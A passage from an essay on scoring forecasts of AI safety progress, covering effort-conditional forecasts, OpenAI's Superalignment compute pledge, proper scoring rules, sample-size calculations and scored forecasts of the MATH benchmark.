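Under this remedy, the largest possible payment grows without limit as the chance of the unlikely option shrinks. The manager must be willing to hire the slower developer occasionally, and Chen and colleagues admit that a promise to do so isn't credible. They also don't consider forecasters who have another stake in the decision. That is a large omission for AI safety, where the people who know most about a problem are often the ones applying for funding.

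### What random funding would cost

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson proposes a less harmful version, which randomly rejects about 5% of the proposals that the markets would otherwise have approved. He argues that dropping a good change usually does much less harm than adopting a bad one. He concedes that forecasts of what happens if a proposal goes ahead could still be biased. A reader asked whether the markets would also have to be conditional on the decision being random. It seems they would, because otherwise the few good proposals rejected at random would be pooled with the many rejected for being bad.

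The lottery can also run in the opposite direction. A funder collects a hundred proposals and forecasts of how each would turn out, funds five at random exactly as written, and scores only the forecasts for those five. Because the forecasters didn't know which five would count, the funder can use all hundred forecasts to decide what to do next.

A foundation that approves 20 safety grants a year at $2 million each would turn down one good proposal a year on average under the 5% rule. That is a modest sacrifice, but the foundation would need about 330 years to collect the 330 unfunded cases from the earlier calculation. Even so, a small lottery could make forecasts more honest from the first year, since forecasters need only know that the draw might happen. The foundation could also restrict the lottery to proposals near its cut-off, where it has little preference about which ones win, though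 it would then learn only about borderline proposals.

Funding projects at random can show what a grant does for a project, but no foundation can run this experiment on a whole field. A team that loses the lottery may get money elsewhere, and nobody can randomly assign whether 30 or 300 people will work on interpretability until 2029. Forecasts about entire problems will still depend on someone's judgement of how much of the apparent effect of effort is due to selection.

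### Units of effort

An effort clause also has to say what it counts.

| Unit | What a judge could check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years | Payrolls, staff lists | A new student counts as much as a leading expert, and people can relabel their work |
| Money | Grant records, accounts | It buys more or less as salaries and chip prices change |
| Computing power | The owner's usage logs, which are rarely public | A percentage means little without the total, the period and the type of chip |
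| Prizes | The public offer | The reward is fixed, but the amount of work it attracts is not |

A forecast conditional on a prize is about the effect of offering the prize, so the condition is easy to verify. A funder considering a prize would want this forecast, but it won't help someone who wants to know how much work the problem takes.

Computing power is the loosest unit of effort in practice, because "safety" covers so many uses of it. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, August 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, its new monitoring requires about 20% more computing power. The 20% of compute that OpenAI pledged to Superalignment in 2023 was for research, but the monitoring overhead may involve no research at all. Either would satisfy a clause that specified only "20% of compute for safety".

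AI systems that do research make all these units harder to interpret, especially researcher-years. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a test bed for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with about 16,000 artificial features, so the right answers were known. Claude repeatedly proposed an idea, programmed it, ran it and wrote up the result. Overnight it raised the F1 score from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day, with occasional hints, it reached 0.97, the same score as a probe. The researcher had thought an SAE could not score that high on this test. One of the improvements came from a 2010 paper that the researcher had never heard of.

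Each training run took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, which could therefore do about 36 runs in a twelve-hour night. People contributed at most two days of part-time attention, or less than a hundredth of a researcher-year, so an effort clause written in researcher-years would measure almost no effort.

Finding out whether the improvements work on real language models was much more expensive. Testing one change properly can easily cost over $1,000 in computing power, because the standard measures are noisy and often disagree. The results so far were mixed, and Claude's version of the 2010 method seemed to break on language models at its original setting. A commenter suspected that many reported gains from automated research are noise, since an AI can try far more ideas than a person and keep whichever happens to score best. The researcher agreed that some of that had probably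 happened here. The AI made ideas much easier to generate, but validating them was still expensive, so someone forecasting progress on SAEs would want to know the validation budget.

Money is probably the best unit for new forecasts, because salaries, processors and AI subscriptions all appear in the same accounts. But a dollar may buy far more research in 2029 than in 2026, and the forecaster has to allow for that in the probability. A more careful clause would give separate figures for people and computing power.

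With AI researchers, unlike human ones, a funder could also give 50 copies of the same system $100 each to work on a problem and another 50 copies $1,000 each to work on the same problem, then compare the success rates. This would measure the effect of effort directly, without selection bias, and the funder could repeat it on other problems. It would work only for problems that are small enough to finish and easy enough to judge, and copies of one model may all miss the same idea.

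### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI's Superalignment project, announced in July 2023, had both a deadline and a promised level of effort. The company was to solve the problem by July 2027 and spend 20% of its computing power on it over those four years. A footnote specified only that a solution includes evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. It did not specify who would judge on the community's behalf or how many of them would have to agree.

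The team lasted about ten months. Ilya Sutskever, one of its two leaders, voted in November 2023 to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, and never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. In December the team published a paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one. In May 2024 OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. The other leader, Jan Leike, resigned that month, and the company disbanded the team of about 25 people. Kahn's (2024) Fortune report, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, describes leaders repeatedly turning down the team's requests for processors. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first with the bulk in the final year.

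A New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in April 2026, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, reported how much computing power the team actually got. Four people who worked on or closely with the team put its share at 1% to 2% of the company's total, and a researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster with the worst chips. Leike called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool". When he complained, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, reportedly answered that the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving the better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes.

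These percentages have different denominators. The pledge was a share of the computing power secured by July 2023, and the reported 1–2% is a share of the company's computing power, which may have grown since then. If it had tripled, 2% of the new total would equal 6% of the old one. The difference doesn't change the verdict on this pledge, since all of Kahn's sources agreed that the team got nowhere near 20% of the July 2023 amount, but a judge would have to notice it in a closer case.

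A forecast that OpenAI would solve the problem by July 2027, with no condition on effort, stays open until then and resolves on whether OpenAI has solved it. A forecast conditional on the team receiving the computing power is already void.

A forecast conditional on the pledge's exact words is harder to judge. OpenAI committed the computing power to the problem, called the team its "chief basic research bet", and said it expected many other teams to contribute. After the resignations, it said it had folded the researchers into its wider research division, as Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. A judge would therefore have to add up alignment work across the whole company until July 2027. A fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023 may be a small part of what it has now, so the company could conceivably meet the condition in the last few months,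 especially if the judge counted monitoring as alignment work. Because that would be a poor test of a sustained four-year effort, the sensible ruling is to void the forecast. A better clause would have set a minimum for each year and named someone outside the company with access to the usage logs.

Voiding the forecast loses the episode's most useful lesson, which concerns the effort. An organisation's announced effort is itself a claim about the future, made by people with reasons to exaggerate it. In July 2023 a forecaster could have recorded a separate probability that OpenAI would give the team at least 5% of the stated computing power in the first year. Kahn's evidence is that the team's total never came close to the promised 20%, but the question would have resolved NO only if a judge could establish the exact amount, which is another reason the logs matter.

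### Energy costs and grant milestones

Energy researchers have come closest to scoring forecasts that are conditional on effort. They use expert elicitation, which means asking specialists what a technology will cost in some future year, often under several research budgets. The review *Water electrolysis* describes a study in which Schmidt and colleagues questioned ten people from industry and universities about electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen. The experts estimated that more research funding could lower capital costs by 7–24% by 2030, with the smallest effect for the most mature type, and that scaling up production would cut costs by a further 22–29%. Asking about more than one budget allowed the experts to estimate the effect of funding. Nobody will be able to check the 7–24% estimate directly in 2030, because only one budget will have been spent.

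Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence*, found that higher research budgets lowered experts' middle cost estimate and their "breakthrough" estimate, the cost they gave only a 10% chance of beating. The size of the drop varied by technology. The budget had no effect on the experts' confidence.

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts for six energy technologies, starting from various past years, with the costs observed in 2019. They tested forecasts from experts and from two types of simple statistical model. One type uses Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, and the other uses Moore's law, under which it falls by a fixed percentage each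 year. The models' ranges contained the 2019 costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and their middle estimates were closer. Nearly all the technologies improved faster than any of the methods had predicted. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models did, which is worrying because the experts' earlier ranges had missed more often.

These results don't show that safety experts are too pessimistic as well, because an attacker adapts to each new defence and a solar panel doesn't. The comparison between experts and models is still relevant to the choice of method, but safety forecasters mostly lack the long data series that the models need. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* makes the same point about emerging technologies, for which expert judgement is often the only option. The study also scored forecasts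 of cost, not of how research money would affect it, so an expert could have got the 2019 cost right and been badly wrong about what a doubled budget would have done.

Experts may be more useful for rating a problem's traits than for predicting when it will be solved. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026), Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex a technology's design is and how much customisation it needs. They then used the record of other technologies to convert the ratings into rates of cost reduction. When they tested the method on solar and wind power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. For a safety problem, forecasters might ask experts how quickly researchers can test an idea, or how well they can measure success, and use a model to estimate the date. Nobody knows yet whether such traits predict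 progress on safety problems, and there are few solved ones to learn from.

Grant-makers have also scored their own forecasts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, record predictions when they recommend a grant, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will have staff in two more countries by a set date. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 such predictions by March 2022. Of the 1,345 that had come due, staff had judged 743 true or false. The average Brier score, a measure of squared error where lower is better, was 0.217, compared with the 0.250 that predicting 50% every time would have scored.

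That is a modest improvement on guessing. The predictions were reasonably well calibrated, but staff weren't very good at telling which milestones would succeed. Prieto notes that staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes. Predictions above 90% did worst, with only slightly more than half coming true, though there were just 8 of them. Long-range forecasts did about as well as short-range ones, perhaps because staff avoided long-range questions that looked too hard.

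The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, and 487 of the predictions that had come due had not yet been scored. Forecasters could partly influence some outcomes, such as whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant. GiveWell, which recommends charities, has done a similar exercise with 198 resolved forecasts out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023.

The main limitation of the Open Philanthropy data for measuring the effect of effort is that staff logged predictions only after the organisation had approved the grant. Every forecast was therefore about a funded project, and nobody recorded how likely the grantee was to reach the milestone without the grant. Staff could add that second probability to the form in a few seconds, but to score it, Open Philanthropy would have to turn down some grants it wanted to make and still keep track of the applicants.

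## Scoring the forecasts, and scoring the field against them

People use resolved forecasts to judge how accurate a forecaster was and whether a field made more progress than expected. These questions need different calculations, and a forecaster can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Scoring formulas

The most common score for yes-or-no forecasts comes from meteorology, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it. Let q be the stated probability and x the outcome, coded 1 for YES and 0 for NO. Then:

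Brier score = (x − q)²

A forecaster who says 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and the overall score is the average across questions. *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* (Lindgren, 2026) points out that another version, which adds the squared errors for YES and NO, doubles every score. Anyone comparing scores from two sources should check which version each one used.

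A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. To prove this for the Brier score, suppose a forecaster believes p but states q. The expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when q = p, so honesty is the best policy.

Some reasonable-looking formulas fail this test. If the score were the absolute difference between x and q instead of its square, someone who believed 30% would expect a score of 0.42 from saying 30% and 0.30 from saying 0%. Since lower scores are better, they should claim to be certain even though they aren't.

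The logarithmic score is also proper. It depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = −ln(q) after a YES, −ln(1 − q) after a NO

| Stated probability | Brier, YES | Brier, NO | Log, YES | Log, NO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.001 |

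The Brier and log scores differ most for confident mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%. On that question, the experts' Brier score would be about 12% lower than the superforecasters' (0.84 against 0.95), but their log score would be 35% lower (2.45 against 3.77).

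A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad log score, and later successes can't improve the average. The Brier score seems the better default for the small sets of questions available in AI safety, because no single question can dominate the total. The log score is better if the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters, as it might for a catastrophe.

Some forecasts are of a number, such as the best robust accuracy that anyone will reach on a benchmark by the end of 2028. The usual score for these is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let F(y) be the probability the forecaster gives to the result being y or lower, and let x now be the actual result. Then:

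CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

The term 1{y ≥ x} equals 1 when y is at least x, and 0 otherwise. As Lindgren explains, the formula adds up the Brier scores for the question "will the result be y or lower?" over every possible y.

Suppose a forecaster thinks robust accuracy will be either 40% or 60%, with equal probability, and it turns out to be 45%. For each y between 40 and 45, the forecaster gave 50% to the false claim that accuracy would be at most y%, which adds 0.25 per percentage point to the score, or 1.25 in all. For each y between 45 and 60, that claim was true but still got only 50%, which adds 0.25 × 15 = 3.75. There is no penalty elsewhere, so the CRPS is 5 percentage points. Someone who had said "60%" would score 15, because the CRPS of a single number is its distance from the truth.

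For a bell-shaped forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a shortcut. With z = (x − μ)/σ, and with φ and Φ as the standard normal density and cumulative probability:

CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

A forecast centred on 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points would score 9.9 if the result were 45%. With a standard deviation of 5 points it would score a worse 12.2, because the forecaster was too sure of the wrong number. If the result were exactly 60%, the narrower forecast would score better, 1.2 against 2.3.

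Gneiting and Raftery also showed how much damage an improper score can do. They used 16,015 two-day forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model. The errors were about 1.55 times as large as the spread of the five runs suggested, so honest forecasts had to be wider than that. Under four proper scores, the forecasts did best when the team multiplied the spread by between 1.62 and 2.41. Under two improper scores, they did best with multipliers of 0.05 and 0.02, which would mean claiming almost no uncertainty.

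### Forecaster accuracy and field performance

To ask whether a field did better or worse than forecast, add up the outcomes minus the probabilities:

Surplus = Σ(xᵢ − pᵢ)

If YES means a problem yielded, a positive surplus means more problems yielded than the forecaster expected. Stephen Casper's −0.74 for a set of predictions about sparse autoencoders is a score of this kind.

For a calibrated forecaster, an event given probability pᵢ happens with probability pᵢ, so xᵢ − pᵢ averages zero, and so does the surplus. The variance of each term is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)² + (1 − pᵢ)pᵢ² = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the events are independent, the variances add up:

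Variance of the surplus = Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives each of 20 independent problems a 30% chance of yielding. The forecaster expects six to yield, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.21), or about 2. If ten yield, the surplus is +4, or about two standard deviations, which is some evidence that the field beat expectations.

Bad forecasts can still have a surplus of zero. Someone who gives 90% to five problems that remain unsolved and 10% to five that yield has a surplus of zero, but their Brier score is 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time.

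Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, which asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risk from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. All three ratings went up. The median forecaster's Brier score was 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from guessing 50% each time. The forecasts implied 1.55 rises, so the surplus is +1.45, or about 1.8 standard deviations if the events were independent. A positive surplus is bad news here, because YES meant more risk.

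The same idea works for forecasts of a number. F(x) is the probability a forecaster gave to a result no higher than the actual one, x. If the forecaster is calibrated, F(x) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it should average one half. A higher average means that results tended to be higher than forecast. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, ran this check on 69 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. Prieto found no bias across all the questions pooled, because these errors cancelled.

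Prieto measured accuracy separately, using Metaculus's version of the log score, in which higher is better and zero is chance. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site. So the forecasts only narrowly beat chance, even though the pooled surplus was near zero. Anyone who reports a surplus for AI safety should split it by problem, because a surplus on jailbreaks could hide a shortfall on deception detection.

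The surplus also depends on whose forecasts the scorer uses. Suppose six of 20 problems yield. The surplus would be −4 for an optimist who gave all 20 problems a 50% chance, and +4 for a pessimist who gave them all 10%. Neither number shows whether the field did well in any absolute sense, so we need other evidence that the forecaster was calibrated before we can credit or blame the field.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores the field more simply, by comparing AI progress in 2025 with a published scenario. It concludes that quantitative measures moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. This ratio is easier to grasp than a surplus, but on its own it doesn't show how large a shortfall would have been surprising.

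### How many questions it takes

Suppose events of some kind really happen 30% of the time. One forecaster says 30% on every question and another says 50%. On each question, the second forecaster's Brier score minus the first's is:

(x − 0.5)² − (x − 0.3)² = 0.16 − 0.4x

Since x averages 0.3, the gap between the two forecasters' scores averages 0.16 − 0.12 = 0.04 in favor of the better one. The standard deviation of x is √(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.458, so the standard deviation of the gap is 0.4 × 0.458 = 0.183, more than four times the average gap. With n independent questions, the standard error of the average gap is 0.183/√n. For 0.04 to equal two standard errors, √n must be 2 × 0.183/0.04, or about 9.2, which requires about 84 questions.

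Even with 84 questions, the observed gap has only about a 50% chance of reaching two standard errors, because luck will push it below 0.04 about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 165 questions. With 20 questions, the worse forecaster would win outright 11% of the time and tie another 11%.

These forecasters differ by 20 percentage points on every question, which is a large disagreement. If one said 30% and the other 40%, the average gap between their scores would be only 0.01, and would take about 336 questions to reach two standard errors.

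The calculation assumes that both forecasters answer the same questions. Lindgren recommends taking the difference between their scores on each question and estimating the standard error from how much those differences vary. Comparing averages from separate sets of questions is much less reliable, because one set may have been easier.

Lack of independence between questions is a worse problem for AI safety. The same few companies build most of the models, so one new training method can change the answers to many questions at once. A single type of attack may break a dozen defences, and a funding cut may stall several lines of research. Questions about sparse autoencoders are especially closely related, because one discovery about why the method fails could settle most of them. Capability questions have this problem too. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's benchmarks were quite correlated.

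If every pair of questions has a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth only this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A set of 84 questions with a correlation of 0.2 gives less information than five independent questions. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number of questions never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 5 here. Adding questions helps more if they come in unrelated groups. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2 inside each group, about 235 questions would match 84 independent ones.

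Correlation between outcomes leaves a calibrated forecaster's expected surplus at zero but makes large surpluses more common. In the earlier case of 20 problems at 30%, a correlation of 0.2 raises the standard deviation from about 2 to about 4.5. Ten solved problems would then be less than one standard deviation above the expected six, which could easily happen by chance.

### Reference forecasts

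A Brier score means little until we know how hard the questions were. Meteorologists therefore compare it with the score of a simple reference forecast:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / reference's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who matches the reference has 0, and one who does worse than the reference has a negative skill. The choice of reference can determine whether a forecaster appears skilled. Open Philanthropy's Brier score of 0.217 on its grant predictions is 13% better than the score from saying 50% every time. But on questions of which 30% resolve YES, someone who said 30% every time would get a better score, 0.210.

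A base rate is the natural reference for events with a long history, but for safety problems it is hard to choose which past problems to calculate it from. Adversarial robustness, for example, might belong with other computer security problems, where attackers keep finding new methods, or with machine learning benchmarks, where scores tend to rise. Forecasters should name the comparison group when they record a forecast.

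For quantities that people have measured for years, a trend line is hard to beat. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 2022 tournament, 38 questions had resolved. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either of two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The participants' median forecast was considerably more accurate than their individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat "no change" and none that it beat the trend. The simple methods did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Questions about solving safety problems may be similar, so a reference forecast of "still unsolved" could be surprisingly hard to beat.

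The newest option is an AI forecaster, which can answer any question on the day someone registers it, even without a base rate or a trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The human forecasts dated from 2024, and the institute said the comparison grows less reliable with time. On Metaculus, however, professional forecasters were still ahead of the bots in spring 2026, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*.

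*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench entries with a different reference, prediction market prices. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, against 0.100 for the market. That is a skill of 17% relative to the market and 67% relative to always forecasting 50%.

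ForecastBench also shows why an AI reference has to be independent of the forecast it tests. Dominus reports that the benchmark's own models did barely better than saying 50% every time when they couldn't see the market price. Showing them the price improved them greatly, but they would have done better still by copying it. An AI that has read a human's forecast may likewise just repeat it.

The reference must also stay fixed. The superforecasters' published score on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts hadn't changed, because the benchmark rescaled the scores as its pool of questions grew harder. A safety forecaster who wants an AI reference should run a named model on the day of the forecast, save its probability and never update it.

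Forecasters can also game the skill formula, because its denominator depends on the outcome. Suppose that on a single question the reference forecast is 10% and the forecaster believes 30%. The reference's Brier score is 0.81 after a YES and 0.01 after a NO, so the forecaster's squared error counts 81 times as much after a NO as after a YES. The forecaster therefore maximizes expected skill by stating about 0.5%. Gneiting and Raftery note that this advantage fades as the number of independent forecasts grows, but safety forecasters will rarely have many. Subtracting one Brier score from the other, instead of dividing, removes the incentive.

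### Void questions and unsolved problems

The survey that Epoch AI analysed had a fourth question about OpenAI's risk ratings, on persuasion, with a median forecast of 40%. OpenAI removed that category during the year, so the question was void. Leaving it out gives the Brier score of 0.258 calculated above. A YES ruling would have raised the average to 0.283. A NO ruling, on the grounds that the rating never rose, would have lowered it to 0.233, and the median forecaster would have beaten a coin flip instead of losing to it.

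With so few questions, one ruling can reverse the verdict, so whoever publishes the score should also publish the number of void questions. Ideally, they would also give the best and worst scores those questions could have produced.

Partial successes raise the same difficulty. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) graded ten forecasts from the previous year as two hits, five partials and three misses. The success rate is 20% if partials count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. The report publishes a reason for each verdict, so readers can regrade the partials.

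Counting only the problems that were solved is a more serious error. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to each of 20 problems and six of them yield, as expected. The surplus is zero and the Brier score is 0.21. Someone who looks back only at the six successes will find a surplus of +4.2 and a Brier score of 0.49, and will conclude that the forecaster was far too pessimistic. By the same method, a forecaster who gave all 20 problems 90% would get an excellent score of 0.01, compared with 0.57 on the full set.

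This can happen without dishonesty, because solved problems produce papers and announcements while unsolved ones mostly don't. It also happens when people score too early. A forecast that something will happen "by the end of 2029" can resolve YES at any time before then, but NO only at the end. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored ten forecasts five months early, after one of them seemed to have come true. An early check is useful as long as the forecaster scores all ten again at the deadline.

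### Ranges that are too narrow

In November 2024, Nicholas Carlini, who also worked on the retest of 12 language-model defences, invited readers of *You should forecast the future of AI* to answer about 30 questions. Readers gave a probability for half of the questions and, for the rest, a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini promised to remind them of their predictions every January from 2026 to 2030. In 2025, he analysed the responses and concluded that readers had tended to be overconfident.

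Later grading of a different survey gives a more mixed picture. Epoch AI analysed forecasts for 2025 in which people could add ranges they were 80% sure would contain the true value. If the group was well calibrated, about 80% of those ranges should contain it.

| Question | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
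| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |

Of all 906 ranges, about 77% contained the result, which is close to the target. But there were only seven results, so the ranges are far from being 906 independent tests. If revenue had grown as forecasters expected, the same people would have looked well calibrated or even underconfident. The OSWorld result rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI first published its analysis, which is a good reason to keep every original range and rescore it when a result changes.

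FrontierMath shows that a crowd's median forecast can be almost exactly right even when nearly a quarter of its members give ranges that miss the actual result. Someone relying on one expert's range for a safety problem doesn't get the benefit of combining many forecasts.

Prieto found clearer signs of overconfidence in the Metaculus tournament. When a forecast was too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. For a calibrated forecaster, only one in five results below the median should fall that low.

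However, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at a 2016 survey of 352 AI experts and reports that their 90% ranges had failed only once, on when AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds. Ranges too wide to be useful could produce the same record, so counting hits is not enough to judge the forecasts.

Gneiting and Raftery's interval score accounts for width. For a 90% range, the score is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and lower is better. Suppose one forecaster says robust accuracy will be between 40% and 60%, and another says between 30% and 70%. If the result is 50%, the first scores 20 and the second 40. If it is 65%, the first scores 20 + 20 × 5 = 120 and the second still scores 40.

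## What scored forecasts of the MATH benchmark teach

The best-documented forecasts of AI capabilities concern MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. Their best model solved 6.9% of the test problems. Six university students, given an hour to solve 20 of the problems by hand, scored between 40% and 90%. Scores rose so slowly with model size that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to reach 40%. The largest model they tested had fewer than 10¹². They concluded that large gains would need new algorithms.

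### The Hypermind contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who helped create MATH, wanted to know how fast scores would rise. In August 2021 his research group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Open Philanthropy funded the contest, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*. For each of four benchmarks, forecasters predicted the best score on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level), a video-recognition test and a test of adversarial robustness. Two more questions were about computing power. Forecasters gave a full probability distribution for each answer.

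The prizes totaled $30,000, or $5,000 per question, but only $3,000 was for 2022. Steinhardt put the number of participants at 60 to 70, so the 2022 prizes averaged about $8 per person per question. Hypermind also limited how wide a distribution could be, which stopped some people from expressing as much doubt as they felt.

The crowd forecast a score of 12.7% on MATH for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU it forecast 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the crowd's 90% ranges. The video forecast was about two points too low, and robustness was the only benchmark on which progress was slower than forecast. In 2021, Steinhardt had been surprised that the crowd expected MATH scores to reach 52% as early as 2025.

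Some people's forecasts missed even without the low pay and clumsy interface that might explain the other misses. Eli Lifland, who led the overall leaderboard on another forecasting platform, INFER, had expected slower progress on MATH than the crowd did. He later estimated a 90% chance that the result would still have landed above his 95th percentile if Hypermind had let him draw any distribution. Hypermind's limit on distributions mattered more on MMLU, where he estimated a 40% chance that removing it would have brought the result inside his 90% range. In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland reports finishing 70th of 146 forecasters for 2022, despite missing badly on two questions.

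Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record, about $2,500 for a forecast made with software that didn't have the limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score in 2026 would be higher than the one already reached in June 2022. Lifland belongs to Samotsvety, so these two misses are not fully independent.

Nobody knows how machine-learning researchers in general would have done, because they recorded no forecasts. Steinhardt suspected that most of them would have done worse than the crowd, as he would have.

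### A jump at the deadline

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model that Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They built it by further training an existing language model, PaLM, on mathematical web pages and papers. Minerva generated 64 step-by-step solutions to each problem and gave the most common final answer. It had about 5.4 × 10¹¹ parameters, far fewer than the earlier estimate of 10³⁵, which had wrongly assumed that methods would stay the same.

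Steinhardt says Google released the result on the day the question resolved, while Planned Obsolescence dates it one day earlier. The best previously published score was 6.9%. If the deadline had been a week earlier, the crowd's 12.7% would have been too high, and people might have concluded that forecasters were too optimistic about AI.

Such close calls may be rare. When Prieto reviewed the biggest surprises in the Metaculus AI tournament, none seemed to come from a paper that appeared just before the deadline. Still, a question about the score on one date is risky whenever progress comes in jumps. Asking when a model would first reach 50% would have been safer, because a paper that appears a day late changes the answer by only a day. The crowd would still have looked wrong by about three years.

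Part of the jump came from ability that models already had but nobody had measured. The old record of 6.9% was set by a version of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, a model already publicly available from OpenAI, and it scored 19.1%. The contest's forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would exceed 20% by June 2022. The problems may also have been easier than people assumed. A commenter on the Planned Obsolescence essay who had looked through the dataset judged that many, perhaps most, were routine calculations.

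### Which scores counted

A mathematics problem has one right answer, and a program can check it. Even so, the best MATH score depended heavily on the rules.

| When | What the rules would have to allow | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | One answer per problem | 33.6% |
| June 2022 | The most common of 64 answers | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | Training on permitted data only | 69.6% |
| June 2023 | Training on other data as well | 78% |
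| August 2023 | Writing and running code | 84.3% |

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports both June 2023 scores. Its best system learned from people's ratings of individual reasoning steps and solved 78% of a representative subset of the test problems. Steinhardt resolved the question at 69.6% because the higher-scoring system was trained on data that the rules forbade. A judge who read only the paper's abstract would have resolved it at 78%.

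The 84.3% came from a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. The paper appeared after the 2023 deadline, but it raised the question of whether such scores would count in later years. One of MATH's creators said they wouldn't, and had already stated this rule in a Metaculus comment in early 2022. The original competitions banned calculators, and so did the test on university students. On many of the harder problems, a short program can try a thousand possible answers until one works, which shows little about problem-solving.

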